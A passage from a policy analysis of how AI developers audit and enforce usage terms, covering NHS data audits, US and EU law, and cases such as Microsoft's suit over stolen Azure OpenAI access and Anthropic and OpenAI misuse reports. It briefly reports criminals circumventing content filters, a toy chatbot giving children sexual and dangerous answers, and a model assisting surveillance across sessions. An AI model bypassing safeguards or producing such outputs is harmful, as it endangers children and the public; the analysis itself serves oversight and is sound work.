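None of the organizations lost access because of these breaches, according to The BMJ. NHS Digital could suspend the supply of data, but said it had to weigh this against harm to patients, since commissioners could not commission services without data and a clinical trial that lost its data would not deliver its benefits. These reasons are serious, but they apply to most recipients, and a recipient that knows this has little to fear from an audit. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, could not say whether NHS Digital had ever reported a company or university to it for breaching an agreement.

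According to medConfidential, the data company Harvey Walsh broke its contract in 2016, did badly in another audit published in 2017, and kept receiving hospital data. medConfidential campaigns for patient privacy, so it has reason to highlight the worst cases.

Audits can lower risk without a penalty if they lead the audited company to fix the problems found. NHS Digital rated the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) high risk in December 2021, and The BMJ counted ten ways in which the company had broken its agreement. According to NHS Digital, GSK replied that its existing systems already mitigated any risk to the data. NHS Digital conducted a desk-based review of GSK's action plan and evidence between January and April 2022, and later lowered the rating to low. Because GSK supplied that evidence itself, the lower rating is weaker evidence that risk fell than a second inspection would have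 been.

### Audits after 2022

NHS England took over NHS Digital's work in early 2023 and has continued the audits. *Data sharing audits 2026* (2026) lists four audits and one follow-up review for July. NHS England introduced a new audit guide in April 2026. It can still suspend access or require a recipient to destroy the data, but it continues to balance any penalty against the effect on patient care.

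Recipients rarely report themselves. *NHS*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Merron, 2026), records no data-breach notifications from recipients between March and December 2023, three in 2024, five in 2025 and two in early 2026. A supplier that relied on notifications alone would have learned of ten problems in three years. These counts are not directly comparable with audit findings, because some of what auditors find would not require a notification.

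The audits also show that an organization receiving data can fail to audit those it shares the data with. In May 2026, NHS England (2026) audited a research unit at the University of Oxford that shares cancer data with other organizations. The unit's agreement required it to audit those organizations and publish the results, but it was not doing so. It had also processed data outside the UK without telling NHS England, a fault it corrected during the audit.

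NHS England found that the University of Bristol had changed its acceptable-use policy for data in December 2025, although the university was required to notify NHS England before making any change.

### A low-risk rating before a leak

UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, receives records from NHS England and licenses them to researchers around the world. In March 2025 NHS England audited how UK Biobank managed these researchers, whom the contracts call sub-licensees. The auditors took a random sample of 25 from a list that UK Biobank provided, and examined agreements, applications and annual reports from UK Biobank's own files. Six of the 25 had not completed their latest annual report, but the auditors accepted UK Biobank's explanations and rated the overall risk low.

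In April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data was for sale on a Chinese shopping site. UK Biobank's own monitoring had not detected any of the listings. UK Biobank (2026) traced three listings to research projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the hospitals said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account to export the data. The data contained no names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought it.

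The audit had little chance of preventing this. Suppose UK Biobank had 3,000 projects and three of them were going to leak data. A random sample of 25 would have included at least one of the three only about 2.5% of the time. Even then, the auditors would have seen a signed agreement and an annual report, neither of which reveals a shared password. (The misuse may also have begun after the audit.)

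The auditors found that UK Biobank did not require researchers to show how or where they had destroyed data at the end of a project. In June 2026 its oversight committee reported that about 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. UK Biobank's contracts already allowed it to audit deletion, and the committee recommended that it do so, concentrating on the highest risks.

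UK Biobank responded much more harshly than in the cases The BMJ described. It banned the institutions it linked to the three listings and, at the government's request, suspended everyone's access to its research platform. Progress Educational Trust (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in phases from September. In November, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Caixin, reported that UK Biobank would vet researchers and institutions more thoroughly and strengthen its monitoring and penalties. It also plans to check every file that leaves the platform. Doing this by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system.

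### What helps auditors find problems

Research on factories offers some guidance on who should carry out an audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' compliance with codes of conduct on matters such as working hours and safety. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience, when they worked in all-male teams, when they had visited the same factory before, or when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

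A later audit might find fewer violations because the factory has improved, so the researchers had to separate that effect from the effect of sending the same auditor back. They also had only the auditors' reports, not an independent count of the violations at each factory.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

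An AI developer should choose and pay the auditor itself, and change auditors between visits. A test that does not depend on the deployer's paperwork is also valuable. When NHS Digital audited the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which supplies researchers with patient data, government statisticians analyzed the datasets directly. Sending planted errors through a hospital's drafting software would be a similar test.

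### Audit rights in AI contracts

The rights that AI developers hold over deployers are mostly narrower. Anthropic can request information from customers on Amazon's cloud, but this right does not expressly let its staff visit a customer or test a product from the inside. OpenAI can have a customer suspend an end user, which helps it respond to a breach but not find one.

Microsoft's standard customer agreement has allowed the company to verify customers' compliance on 30 days' notice by sending an independent auditor or asking for a self-audit. Software companies have traditionally used such clauses to find customers who use more copies than they have paid for. An auditor who counts licences would not learn whether a customer meets a condition of use, such as having a nurse read AI-written drafts.

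None of these rights clearly extends to the hospital. In Europe, when a developer processes personal data on a software firm's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR gives the firm a right to audit the developer. That right may well be stronger than any right the developer has to audit the firm.

No developer appears to have published an account of auditing a deployer for compliance with a usage policy. Anthropic's enforcement figures count banned accounts and appeals, but not requests for information. Its reviews of customers with reduced safeguards are probably the closest thing to an audit, though they cover few organizations. Developers may be questioning deployers in private, but a safety case would have to include how many deployers they questioned, how they chose them and what they found.

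### Whether an unused right still deters

Even an unused audit right might make a deployer more careful, because the deployer does not know whether the developer plans an audit. The clause may also prompt the deployer to keep records it would otherwise throw away, and employees may hesitate to falsify records that an outsider could read.

How strong this effect is depends on what the firm expects to lose. Suppose a software firm can save $50,000 a year by skipping the clinician's review, and losing access to the model would cost it $2 million. If the developer audits one deployer in 50 each year and would notice the missing review 80% of the time, the expected loss is

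$2,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.8 = $32,000.

A firm that cared only about money would skip the review. If the developer audited one deployer in 20, the expected loss from skipping it would be $80,000 and the firm would comply. But if the developer cut off only one in ten of the firms it caught, the expected loss would fall to $8,000, and the extra audits would achieve little. Bad publicity could increase the expected loss if the developer published its findings, as NHS England does.

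A new deployer may take the audit clause seriously, but after several years without an audit it has reason to lower its estimate of the risk of one. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that credible audits change behavior, but auditors visited those plants, so it doesn't show that an unused right would have the same effect.

A developer could test this by adding an audit clause to a random half of its new contracts and auditing no one for a year. It could then compare how many firms in each group complied with a duty that outsiders can observe, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI. If 60% of firms without the clause complied and 75% of firms with it did, the developer would need about 150 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

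## Whether the terms can be enforced in law

If an audit shows that a software firm has dropped the clinician's review, the developer can close the firm's account without going to court. But it needs a legal claim to do more, such as collect damages or stop someone who already has a copy of the model from using it. Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that developers often have such a claim. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, they examine the possible claims under US law, starting with copyright.

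### A licence with nothing to license

Software companies usually enforce restrictions on use through copyright. A programmer might release code for noncommercial use only. A business that copies it for commercial use does so without permission, so the programmer can sue for infringement. This works only if copyright protects the code.

Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably protects neither a model's outputs nor its weights. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, and it compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, so most generated text and images don't qualify. Developers rarely claim the outputs, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms assign them to the user. An automated training process, rather than a person, sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The weights also work as a procedure, and US law excludes procedures from copyright.

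Copyright also protects compiled software, which, like weights, is a string of numbers that few people can read. Henderson and Lemley argue that the two differ because a person wrote the source code behind the software, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Copyright probably does protect the code that runs a model, but users can replace that code. A developer could also argue that its weights contain copies of works it owns, but that argument would help the authors who are suing developers for copying books and articles into their models.

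Henderson and Lemley present this as the likely outcome, not as settled law. If they are right, developers of downloadable models would be worst affected, because they can't suspend a user and may have no copyright to sue over.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

A developer without copyright can still sue for breach of contract. US courts generally enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, but not terms that are only available through a link on a site. Most large developers meet this standard, but other people often repost open-weight models on pages where users don't have to agree to any terms.

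The next obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright, even for material that copyright doesn't protect. Congress left facts and ideas free to copy, and a company could undo that choice if its website terms could forbid copying them.

Courts disagree about how far copyright law preempts contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. In 2022 another appeals court took a different view, holding that copyright law preempted a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius, which didn't own the lyrics, had accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. In 2024 a federal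 judge in California likewise rejected an attempt by the social network X to stop a company from copying and selling public posts.

A ban on using a model's outputs to train a competitor looks much like Genius's claim, because in both cases a company that doesn't hold the copyright is trying to control copying. Henderson and Lemley expect such bans to do worst in court, partly because they also restrict competition. They expect responsible-use terms to do better, since these often concern deception, privacy or public safety. If a group used ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign, OpenAI could argue that it objected to the deception, not the copying. The terms most likely to be enforced are specific ones that have little to do with copying.

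By that standard, a rule requiring clinicians to review medical drafts should do well. The judge in X's case also said that the contract before him was not one negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A developer's contract with a large software firm may be closer to that kind. The preemption argument is therefore much weaker against terms that bind commercial deployers than against terms that bind the general public.

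Even so, a developer that wins against the software firm has no contract claim against a hospital that never agreed to its terms. Henderson and Lemley add that developers may not want to test these questions in court. Developers train models on websites whose terms may forbid it, and a ruling that strengthened the developers' terms could also strengthen the websites' terms.

### Laws against hacking

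The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who enter a computer, or part of one, without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access don't violate the Act merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. A subscriber who asks a model for something the policy prohibits has therefore broken the terms but probably hasn't violated the Act.

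The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a model's safeguards count as such a lock, partly because people can get past them by accident in ordinary use. The Copyright Office took a similar position in 2024. Henderson and Lemley expect developers to have a stronger case against someone who bypasses a login.

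### Microsoft's suit over stolen access

According to Henderson and Lemley, model creators had suspended accounts for breaches of these terms, but none had sought money or a court order. They mention, however, that Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of Llama, then gave up as the copies spread. A lawsuit by Microsoft seems to contradict their claim more directly.

CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that Microsoft sued ten people in a Virginia federal court on December 19, 2024. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names four of the defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleges that the group used stolen customer credentials to enter the Azure OpenAI Service and generated thousands of harmful images, including intimate images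 of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) adds that members of the group resold access and that Microsoft's terms of use prohibit this activity.

The amended complaint makes seven claims:

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The defendants entered its computers without authorization |
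| DMCA, circumvention | They got past the controls on its copyrighted software |
| DMCA, trafficking | They supplied others with tools for doing so |
| Lanham Act (trademarks) | The images carried data naming Microsoft as their source |
| Racketeering law | The group committed a pattern of fraud |
| Trespass to chattels | Unauthorized use burdened its computers |
| Tortious interference | The defendants drained the accounts of customers who had contracts with Microsoft |

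None of these claims is for breach of contract. The complaint describes Microsoft's usage rules at length, but only as background. Microsoft even sued three users who, as far as it could tell, had generated nothing that violated its terms. It could have brought nearly the same case without a usage policy, because the case depends on the break-in.

Henderson and Lemley's statement therefore still holds if read narrowly. Microsoft obtained a court order against people who had misused a model, but not by enforcing its usage terms. Microsoft was also the model's reseller, and OpenAI was not a plaintiff.

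Part of the DMCA claim would test Henderson and Lemley's reasoning. Microsoft alleges that the defendants circumvented its content filters, and that copyright protects the models inside those filters as creative works. The court issued a preliminary injunction after the first complaint, but that doesn't settle whether Microsoft is right.

These claims would be much harder to bring against a paying customer who made the same images through their own account. That customer would have had permission to access the service, so Microsoft would have to rely mainly on its contract and its power to close the account.

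### What a remedy can still prevent

Closing an account or replacing a password is the fastest remedy. Microsoft says the misuse began in July 2024 and that the defendants would have kept using the stolen credentials beyond September if it had not replaced them. Microsoft sued about three months later, and the injunction then let it seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft reports that members began blaming each other and describes this as a powerful deterrent. The messages it published show alarm, but not that anyone gave up.

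A company's own measures can also fail. Another Microsoft case concerned certificates used to mark software as trustworthy, not AI terms. Internet Cases reports that Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025 without stopping the defendants. In May 2026 a New York federal court cited this as a reason to let Microsoft seize a domain name. An injunction can therefore disable infrastructure that the developer doesn't control, though in both cases it came months after the company first acted.

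Damages are harder to obtain because in a contract case they compensate the developer for its own loss. When a software firm skips the clinician's review, the patient suffers the harm, and the developer may have no financial loss it can measure. Henderson and Lemley also point out that X could not show an injury from the copying of posts it didn't own, and a developer that disclaims ownership of its outputs may have the same problem.

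Some statutes avoid this difficulty by setting the amount of damages. The DMCA allows $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts, so each of its two DMCA claims could bring between $500,000 and $6.25 million without proof of loss. A developer could write a fixed sum into its contracts, like the penalty the European Commission wants in re-export clauses. US courts generally enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss rather than a punishment.

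Many disputes would never reach a public court. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found arbitration clauses in the terms of 51% of the 86 generative AI tools it examined. Many of these clauses exempt intellectual property disputes. If outputs and weights have no copyright, a breach of a usage rule may not qualify for the exemption, in which case the developer would have to take it to a private arbitrator. Because arbitration is usually confidential, a win would do little to warn other customers.

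How much a slow legal remedy helps depends on the harm. If a fraudster would cheat 20 people a month for a year, a court order that stops them after three months spares 180 of the 240 victims, or 75%. An order that comes three months after a single fatal dose or the release of a dangerous pathogen prevents none of that harm.

The threat of damages might still deter a firm, but a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a precaution costs $100,000 a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would cost society $1 billion. The precaution prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, far more than it costs. But if the firm has only $5 million, its own expected loss from the accident is $50,000 a year, so it saves money by skipping the precaution. A safety case can give legal remedies some credit for harms that build up over time, after allowing for the delay, but should give them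 very little for a sudden catastrophe.

### California's duty to pass a term on

Public authorities can sometimes act without relying on a developer's terms. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney used California's unfair-competition law to sue the owners of websites over intimate images made with modified open models. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach, in which legislatures decide which uses of AI are unlawful. California has since combined this approach with a compulsory contract term.

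The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires providers of generative AI to embed a latent disclosure, which is hidden data marking an image, video or audio clip as AI-generated. It applies to publicly accessible systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to maintain the system's ability to include the disclosure. The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer include the disclosure. The licensee must then stop using the system.

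The California AI Transparency Act was originally due to take effect on January 1, 2026. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which the governor approved that October, moved the start date to August 2, 2026. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* summarizes the licensing duty now in force.

According to the National Law Review, a provider must revoke the licence if it knows that a licensee isn't including the disclosures. The statute's wording is narrower, referring to a modification that removes the system's ability to include them. A licensee that keeps this ability but strips the disclosures from finished images may not be covered. The licensing clause also doesn't require the licensee to impose the same duty on its own customers, so the duty is guaranteed to flow down only one step.

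A provider that violates the Act faces a penalty of $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider that ignored a known breach for 30 days after the deadline would therefore owe $150,000, a small sum for a large developer. Government lawyers can also seek an injunction against a licensee that keeps using the system after its license is revoked, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

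Henderson and Lemley see this as a best-effort scheme with very little incentive to comply, because the underlying licence may be unenforceable. Their objection is weaker here than for an ordinary licence, because the statute itself imposes the duty to stop. A court can therefore order a licensee to stop without first deciding whether copyright protects the weights. Enforcement is still difficult in practice, because revoking a licence doesn't delete a downloaded copy, and the person who holds it may be anonymous or abroad.

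The 96 hours also begin only when the provider discovers the modification, and the licensing clause doesn't require it to check for one. Checking would be easy, because the Act requires providers to offer a free detection tool, and staff could run a sample of images from a licensee's product through it. If all the images contained the disclosure, a safety case could cite this as evidence that people will be able to identify AI-generated images, but not that the model is being used lawfully.

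### Exclusions that move duties in Europe

In the European Union, a restriction can change who is legally responsible for an AI system even if nobody sues over it. The EU's AI Act places most of the duties for a high-risk system on its "provider", normally the company that develops it. If a software firm turns a general-purpose assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, which the Act generally treats as high-risk, the firm becomes the provider of the new system under Article 25 and takes on duties such as risk management and technical documentation.

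The original provider normally has to cooperate with the firm and supply the information it needs. It escapes that duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. (Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties to document them for firms that build on them.)

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models give similar effect to a developer's exclusion of a whole market. If a developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out the distribution and use of its model in the EU, and another firm builds the model into a system and puts it on the EU market, the Commission regards that firm as the model's provider. The guidelines set out the Commission's interpretation and don't bind the courts.

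This arrangement has an advantage over a contract, because a regulator can act against the firm even if it never agreed to the developer's terms. But the firm may know far less than the developer about how the model was trained and what it can do. An exclusion can therefore leave the legal duty with the firm when the developer is better able to fulfil it, and in the job-applicant case it can also reduce the help the firm receives.

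Excluding a market in a model's terms doesn't change the model. Suppose 200 European firms are using a downloadable model when its developer excludes the EU. The developer may gain the same legal protection whether 190 of them stop or none do, but the risk from their use falls only if some stop or the remaining firms take more care. A safety case that counts the exclusion as reducing risk would therefore need an estimate of how many firms stopped. If 190 did, it would also have to account for the other ten, since firms that ignore an exclusion are probably less careful than the rest.

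## Discovered breaches and how developers responded

Developers have mostly responded to publicly known breaches of their usage terms by closing accounts or issuing statements, often after a journalist or campaigner exposed the problem. Courts have had little involvement in these cases.

### A military chatbot built on Llama

Meta's use policy for Llama forbids military applications. In June 2024 Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, published a paper on ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on a Llama model. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that they trained the model further on 100,000 military conversations. Their paper did not specify exactly what they meant to use the chatbot for.

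Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) drew on academic papers and outside analysts. According to GZERO Media, Reuters was the first to report the work, on November 1, at least four months after the researchers' paper came out. Meta said that military use broke its terms, but it had no account to close, and the researchers already had their copy of Llama. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, calls enforcement of Llama's military ban a challenge because people can modify a released model for purposes its developer never intended. There is no public sign that the researchers stopped.

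Three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that US defense and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, could use Llama. Arrangements with large contractors usually take longer than three days, so the story probably did not cause the decision. An American contractor building a military tool on Llama could now comply without changing anything, while the Chinese researchers remained in breach. In a safety case based on the number of violations of the military rule, this could have appeared as an improvement even though nobody was using the model differently.

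### An imitation candidate and a teddy bear

In January 2024 OpenAI's rules prohibited using its models for political campaigning or for imitating people without their consent. A start-up called Delphi used the models to build a chatbot for a political action committee that supported Dean Phillips, who was challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. The chatbot spoke as Phillips but told visitors that it was an AI tool.

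The Washington Post reported on the bot days after it went public and asked about OpenAI's rules. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account on January 19, four days before the New Hampshire primary, and Delphi took the bot down.

OpenAI could stop the bot without a contract with the committee, because every answer the bot gave depended on the account of Delphi, the deployer. But after the Post's questions, the committee had asked Delphi to switch the bot to an open-source model. If Delphi had finished the switch before the suspension, OpenAI could not have stopped the bot.

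Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, used an OpenAI model to talk with children. OpenAI's rules forbid using its services to endanger or sexualize minors. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tests toys every year, reported that the bear had discussed sexual topics and told testers where to find dangerous household objects. It is unclear how long the toy had been giving such answers to families who bought it.

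OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a day, and FoloToy stopped selling its toys while it carried out a safety review. The bear was back on sale before the end of the month, and Futurism reported that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access and that the toy now offered newer OpenAI models. The suspension interrupted the harmful use, but whether that use ended depends on how well FoloToy fixed the toy. A safety case could use the episode if OpenAI had made FoloToy pass a test before restoring access and had published the result. This kind of breach is unusually easy to check because a consumer group can repeat its test on a toy from a shop.

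### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The system had been running since 2022, about three years before the report.

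In May 2025, after reviewing the Israeli military's use of its products, Microsoft said it had found no evidence of a breach of its terms, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. It ordered a new review after the August story. On September 25, seven weeks after publication, it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It continued other work for the Israeli government, including cybersecurity.

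The evidence came from Microsoft's own business records, which showed how much storage the customer was using in the Netherlands and which AI services it had bought. Microsoft did not read the unit's files, which it said its privacy commitments ruled out. It presumably held many of the same business records in May, but the reviewers now knew where to look because the reporters had made a specific allegation.

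The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data center within days of the August story, well before Microsoft disabled the services. Microsoft ended the unit's use of those services, but the surveillance may have continued with another supplier.

### Models removed from marketplaces

A marketplace such as Hugging Face can remove models that others upload. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how, in 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from a forum known for extremism. He had already let it post on the forum more than 30,000 times before shutting it off himself.

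In this case it is hard to name a term that Kilcher broke. He had started from GPT-J, an open model with a permissive licence that did not restrict its use, and Hugging Face did not yet have a content policy that covered such a model. Users complained on the model's public discussion page. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticized the experiment but offered to leave the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let people run it with one click. Staff later blocked access completely. The block stopped new downloads from the page, but anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

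Gorwa and Veale report that Hugging Face has since promoted licences as one way to govern how people use models after downloading them. A behavioral-use clause gives a marketplace a written standard to apply, so staff do not have to invent one during a controversy. But the marketplace can check only whether an uploader has kept the original licence, not what a downloader does with the model. Gorwa and Veale call moderation through licences creative but potentially unsustainable.

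The marketplaces' own rules also vary. Of 11 marketplaces compared in November 2023, nine had a content policy. A model that one site removes can therefore reappear on another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model marketplace Civitai banned models made to reproduce real people's likenesses. Two months later, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where users had reuploaded them.

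### What Anthropic found in its own traffic

Journalists and campaigners found most of these breaches in public products or documents. Developers also search their own traffic and publish some of what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons work and the copying of its models' abilities.

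Anthropic found seven of its nine cases of covert political influence through its own detection and investigations. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, led it to an operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI gave Anthropic the tip that led it to a Kenyan operation, after seeing someone OpenAI had banned return to OpenAI's service.

Even breaches that Anthropic discovered on its own could continue for some time before it acted. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles. The sites were posting nearly identical stories within minutes of each other on September 11, 2025, but Anthropic's report covers a period beginning in December. The network had therefore been active for well over two months before Anthropic removed the account. Anthropic says it acted early because the sites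 had not yet gained a real audience. Audience size is a fair measure of harm, but it doesn't measure how quickly Anthropic enforced its rule.

One of the fraud cases involved a deployer, an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. It advertised them as fully human, although about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed that customers were paying under false pretenses. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and gave information to other AI developers, Apple and Google. It did not say whether the apps had closed.

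Several other operations continued after the bans:

- In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for dangerous virus research. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-data-retention contracts.
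- A consultant used Claude to write software for a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic's policy forbids this, and it banned the account. The system itself runs on local computers with a local model, so the ban stopped further engineering help but not the surveillance.
- Anthropic accuses Alibaba of training its own models on Claude's answers without permission, and counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

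The Alibaba case shows a limit of controlling a model by hosting it. Anthropic can refuse further requests, but it cannot take back 151 million answers, and anyone who stored them can keep training on them. The Malian software is similar, since both customers wanted something they could keep using after their accounts closed.

Some of the people Anthropic cut off had never accepted its terms. One intruder attacked European political organizations for a month using only stolen keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. Closing the account behind a stolen key also cuts off the honest customer who owns it. Better key security would do more to prevent this kind of misuse than any wording in the usage policy, and a safety case should credit the security for that protection.

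### OpenAI's returning propagandists

OpenAI's reports show the same pattern. In October 2024 the company described a covert influence operation of Russian origin, which it called "Stop News". A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) announced more bans, this time over content aimed at Africa and the UK. The operators appeared to work for a marketing company, and they had also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI found the breach twice, but its first bans did not end the operation.

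OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that some researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates. Outsiders could check those affiliations without seeing OpenAI's logs.

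In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one Russian and one Iranian operation. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators set up a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. OpenAI banned the accounts, but much of what the center published appeared to be the employees' own research, which they could continue without ChatGPT. The operation also produced fake leaked documents, and the ban made this harder, at least until the operators found a different tool.

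OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that malicious activity is rarely limited to one platform and may involve several AI models. A ban by one developer therefore removes less risk than that developer would infer from its own records, unless it warns other developers, as OpenAI did about the Kenyan operation.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Term broken | Who found it | How long it had lasted | What the developer or host did | Did the harmful use stop? |
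|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military chatbot on Llama | No military use | Reuters and outside analysts | At least four months | Said the use broke its terms | No sign of it |
| Imitation candidate | No campaigning or impersonation | The Washington Post | Days | Suspended the deployer | Yes |
| Teddy bear | Protection of minors | A consumer group | Unknown | Suspended the deployer, then reportedly restored access | Interrupted; the toy returned after a review |
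| Israeli intelligence unit | No mass surveillance of civilians | The Guardian and partners | About three years | Disabled some services | On those services, but the data had reportedly moved |
| GPT-4chan | No clear term | Users of Hugging Face | Three days before the chief executive stepped in | Blocked access | New downloads stopped; existing copies still work |
| Dating apps | No fraud or deception | Anthropic | At least two weeks | Banned accounts and told other companies | Unknown |
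| Covert research platform | No access from unsupported countries | Anthropic | Unknown | Banned accounts and helped take down relays | No, the operator returned within days |
| Malian surveillance system | No surveillance without consent | Anthropic | Unknown | Banned the account | No, the system runs locally |
| Copying by Alibaba | No unauthorized training on answers | Anthropic | At least May to July 2026 | Banned accounts | Moved to other accounts after a ban |
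| "Stop News" | No covert influence operations | OpenAI | At least a year, with a ban in between | Banned accounts twice | Not after the first ban |

Outsiders exposed breaches using public evidence (a published paper, a website, a toy in a shop), except in the case of the Israeli unit, where reporters relied on inside sources. Developers found breaches that left traces in their own traffic. A software firm that quietly drops a clinician's review leaves neither kind of evidence, and none of the ten cases resembles this one.

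Publicity seems to speed up the response. OpenAI acted within about a day of the reports on the candidate and the bear. The clearest evidence is that Microsoft's reviews in May and September reached different conclusions about the same customer under the same terms. However, the table would omit any problem a developer fixed quietly before anyone wrote about it, so the cases cannot show how often developers act without public pressure.

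Suspension worked best against identifiable deployers with a public product and a reason to stay in business. Delphi took down its bot, and FoloToy stopped its sales and reviewed its toys. Both companies needed OpenAI's goodwill to keep using its models. The operators who returned had hidden their identities from the start and treated accounts as disposable. If such an operator works for 90 days before each ban and needs three days to get back in, they lose only about 3% of their time to bans.

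The safety case should therefore estimate separately how much a suspension achieves against each group. For a known deployer, it might cite the time from a credible report to suspension and the tests the deployer must pass to regain access. For disposable accounts, it needs to state how long the operator takes to return, which Anthropic has published for the covert platform but not for most of its other cases. For a downloaded model, a public statement by the developer should get no credit unless someone can show that users changed their behavior because of it.

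### The breaches that are missing

Like the ban totals, a published list of breaches leaves out those that nobody found, and it also leaves out those that the developer found but chose not to publish. Anthropic says that its cases are not typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. It deserves credit for including failures, such as the operator who returned and a surveillance case in which the model fulfilled the user's requests over many sessions without intervention. But a developer that publishes its own record has an interest in choosing cases where its investigators did well, and outsiders rarely have the logs needed to challenge its account.

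Larger samples can have the same problem. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards or investigators had caught all of them. If skilled intruders escape detection more often than clumsy ones, the sample will make intruders look clumsier than they are.

Searching the activity of a defined group gives better evidence. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search counts both harmless use and possible misuse, but it covers only the users Anthropic had linked to those institutions.

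Developers could also learn something about the missing breaches by comparing what they find with what outsiders find. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a later catch carries the mark. For breaches, the estimate is

total breaches ≈ (found by developer × found by outsiders) / found by both.

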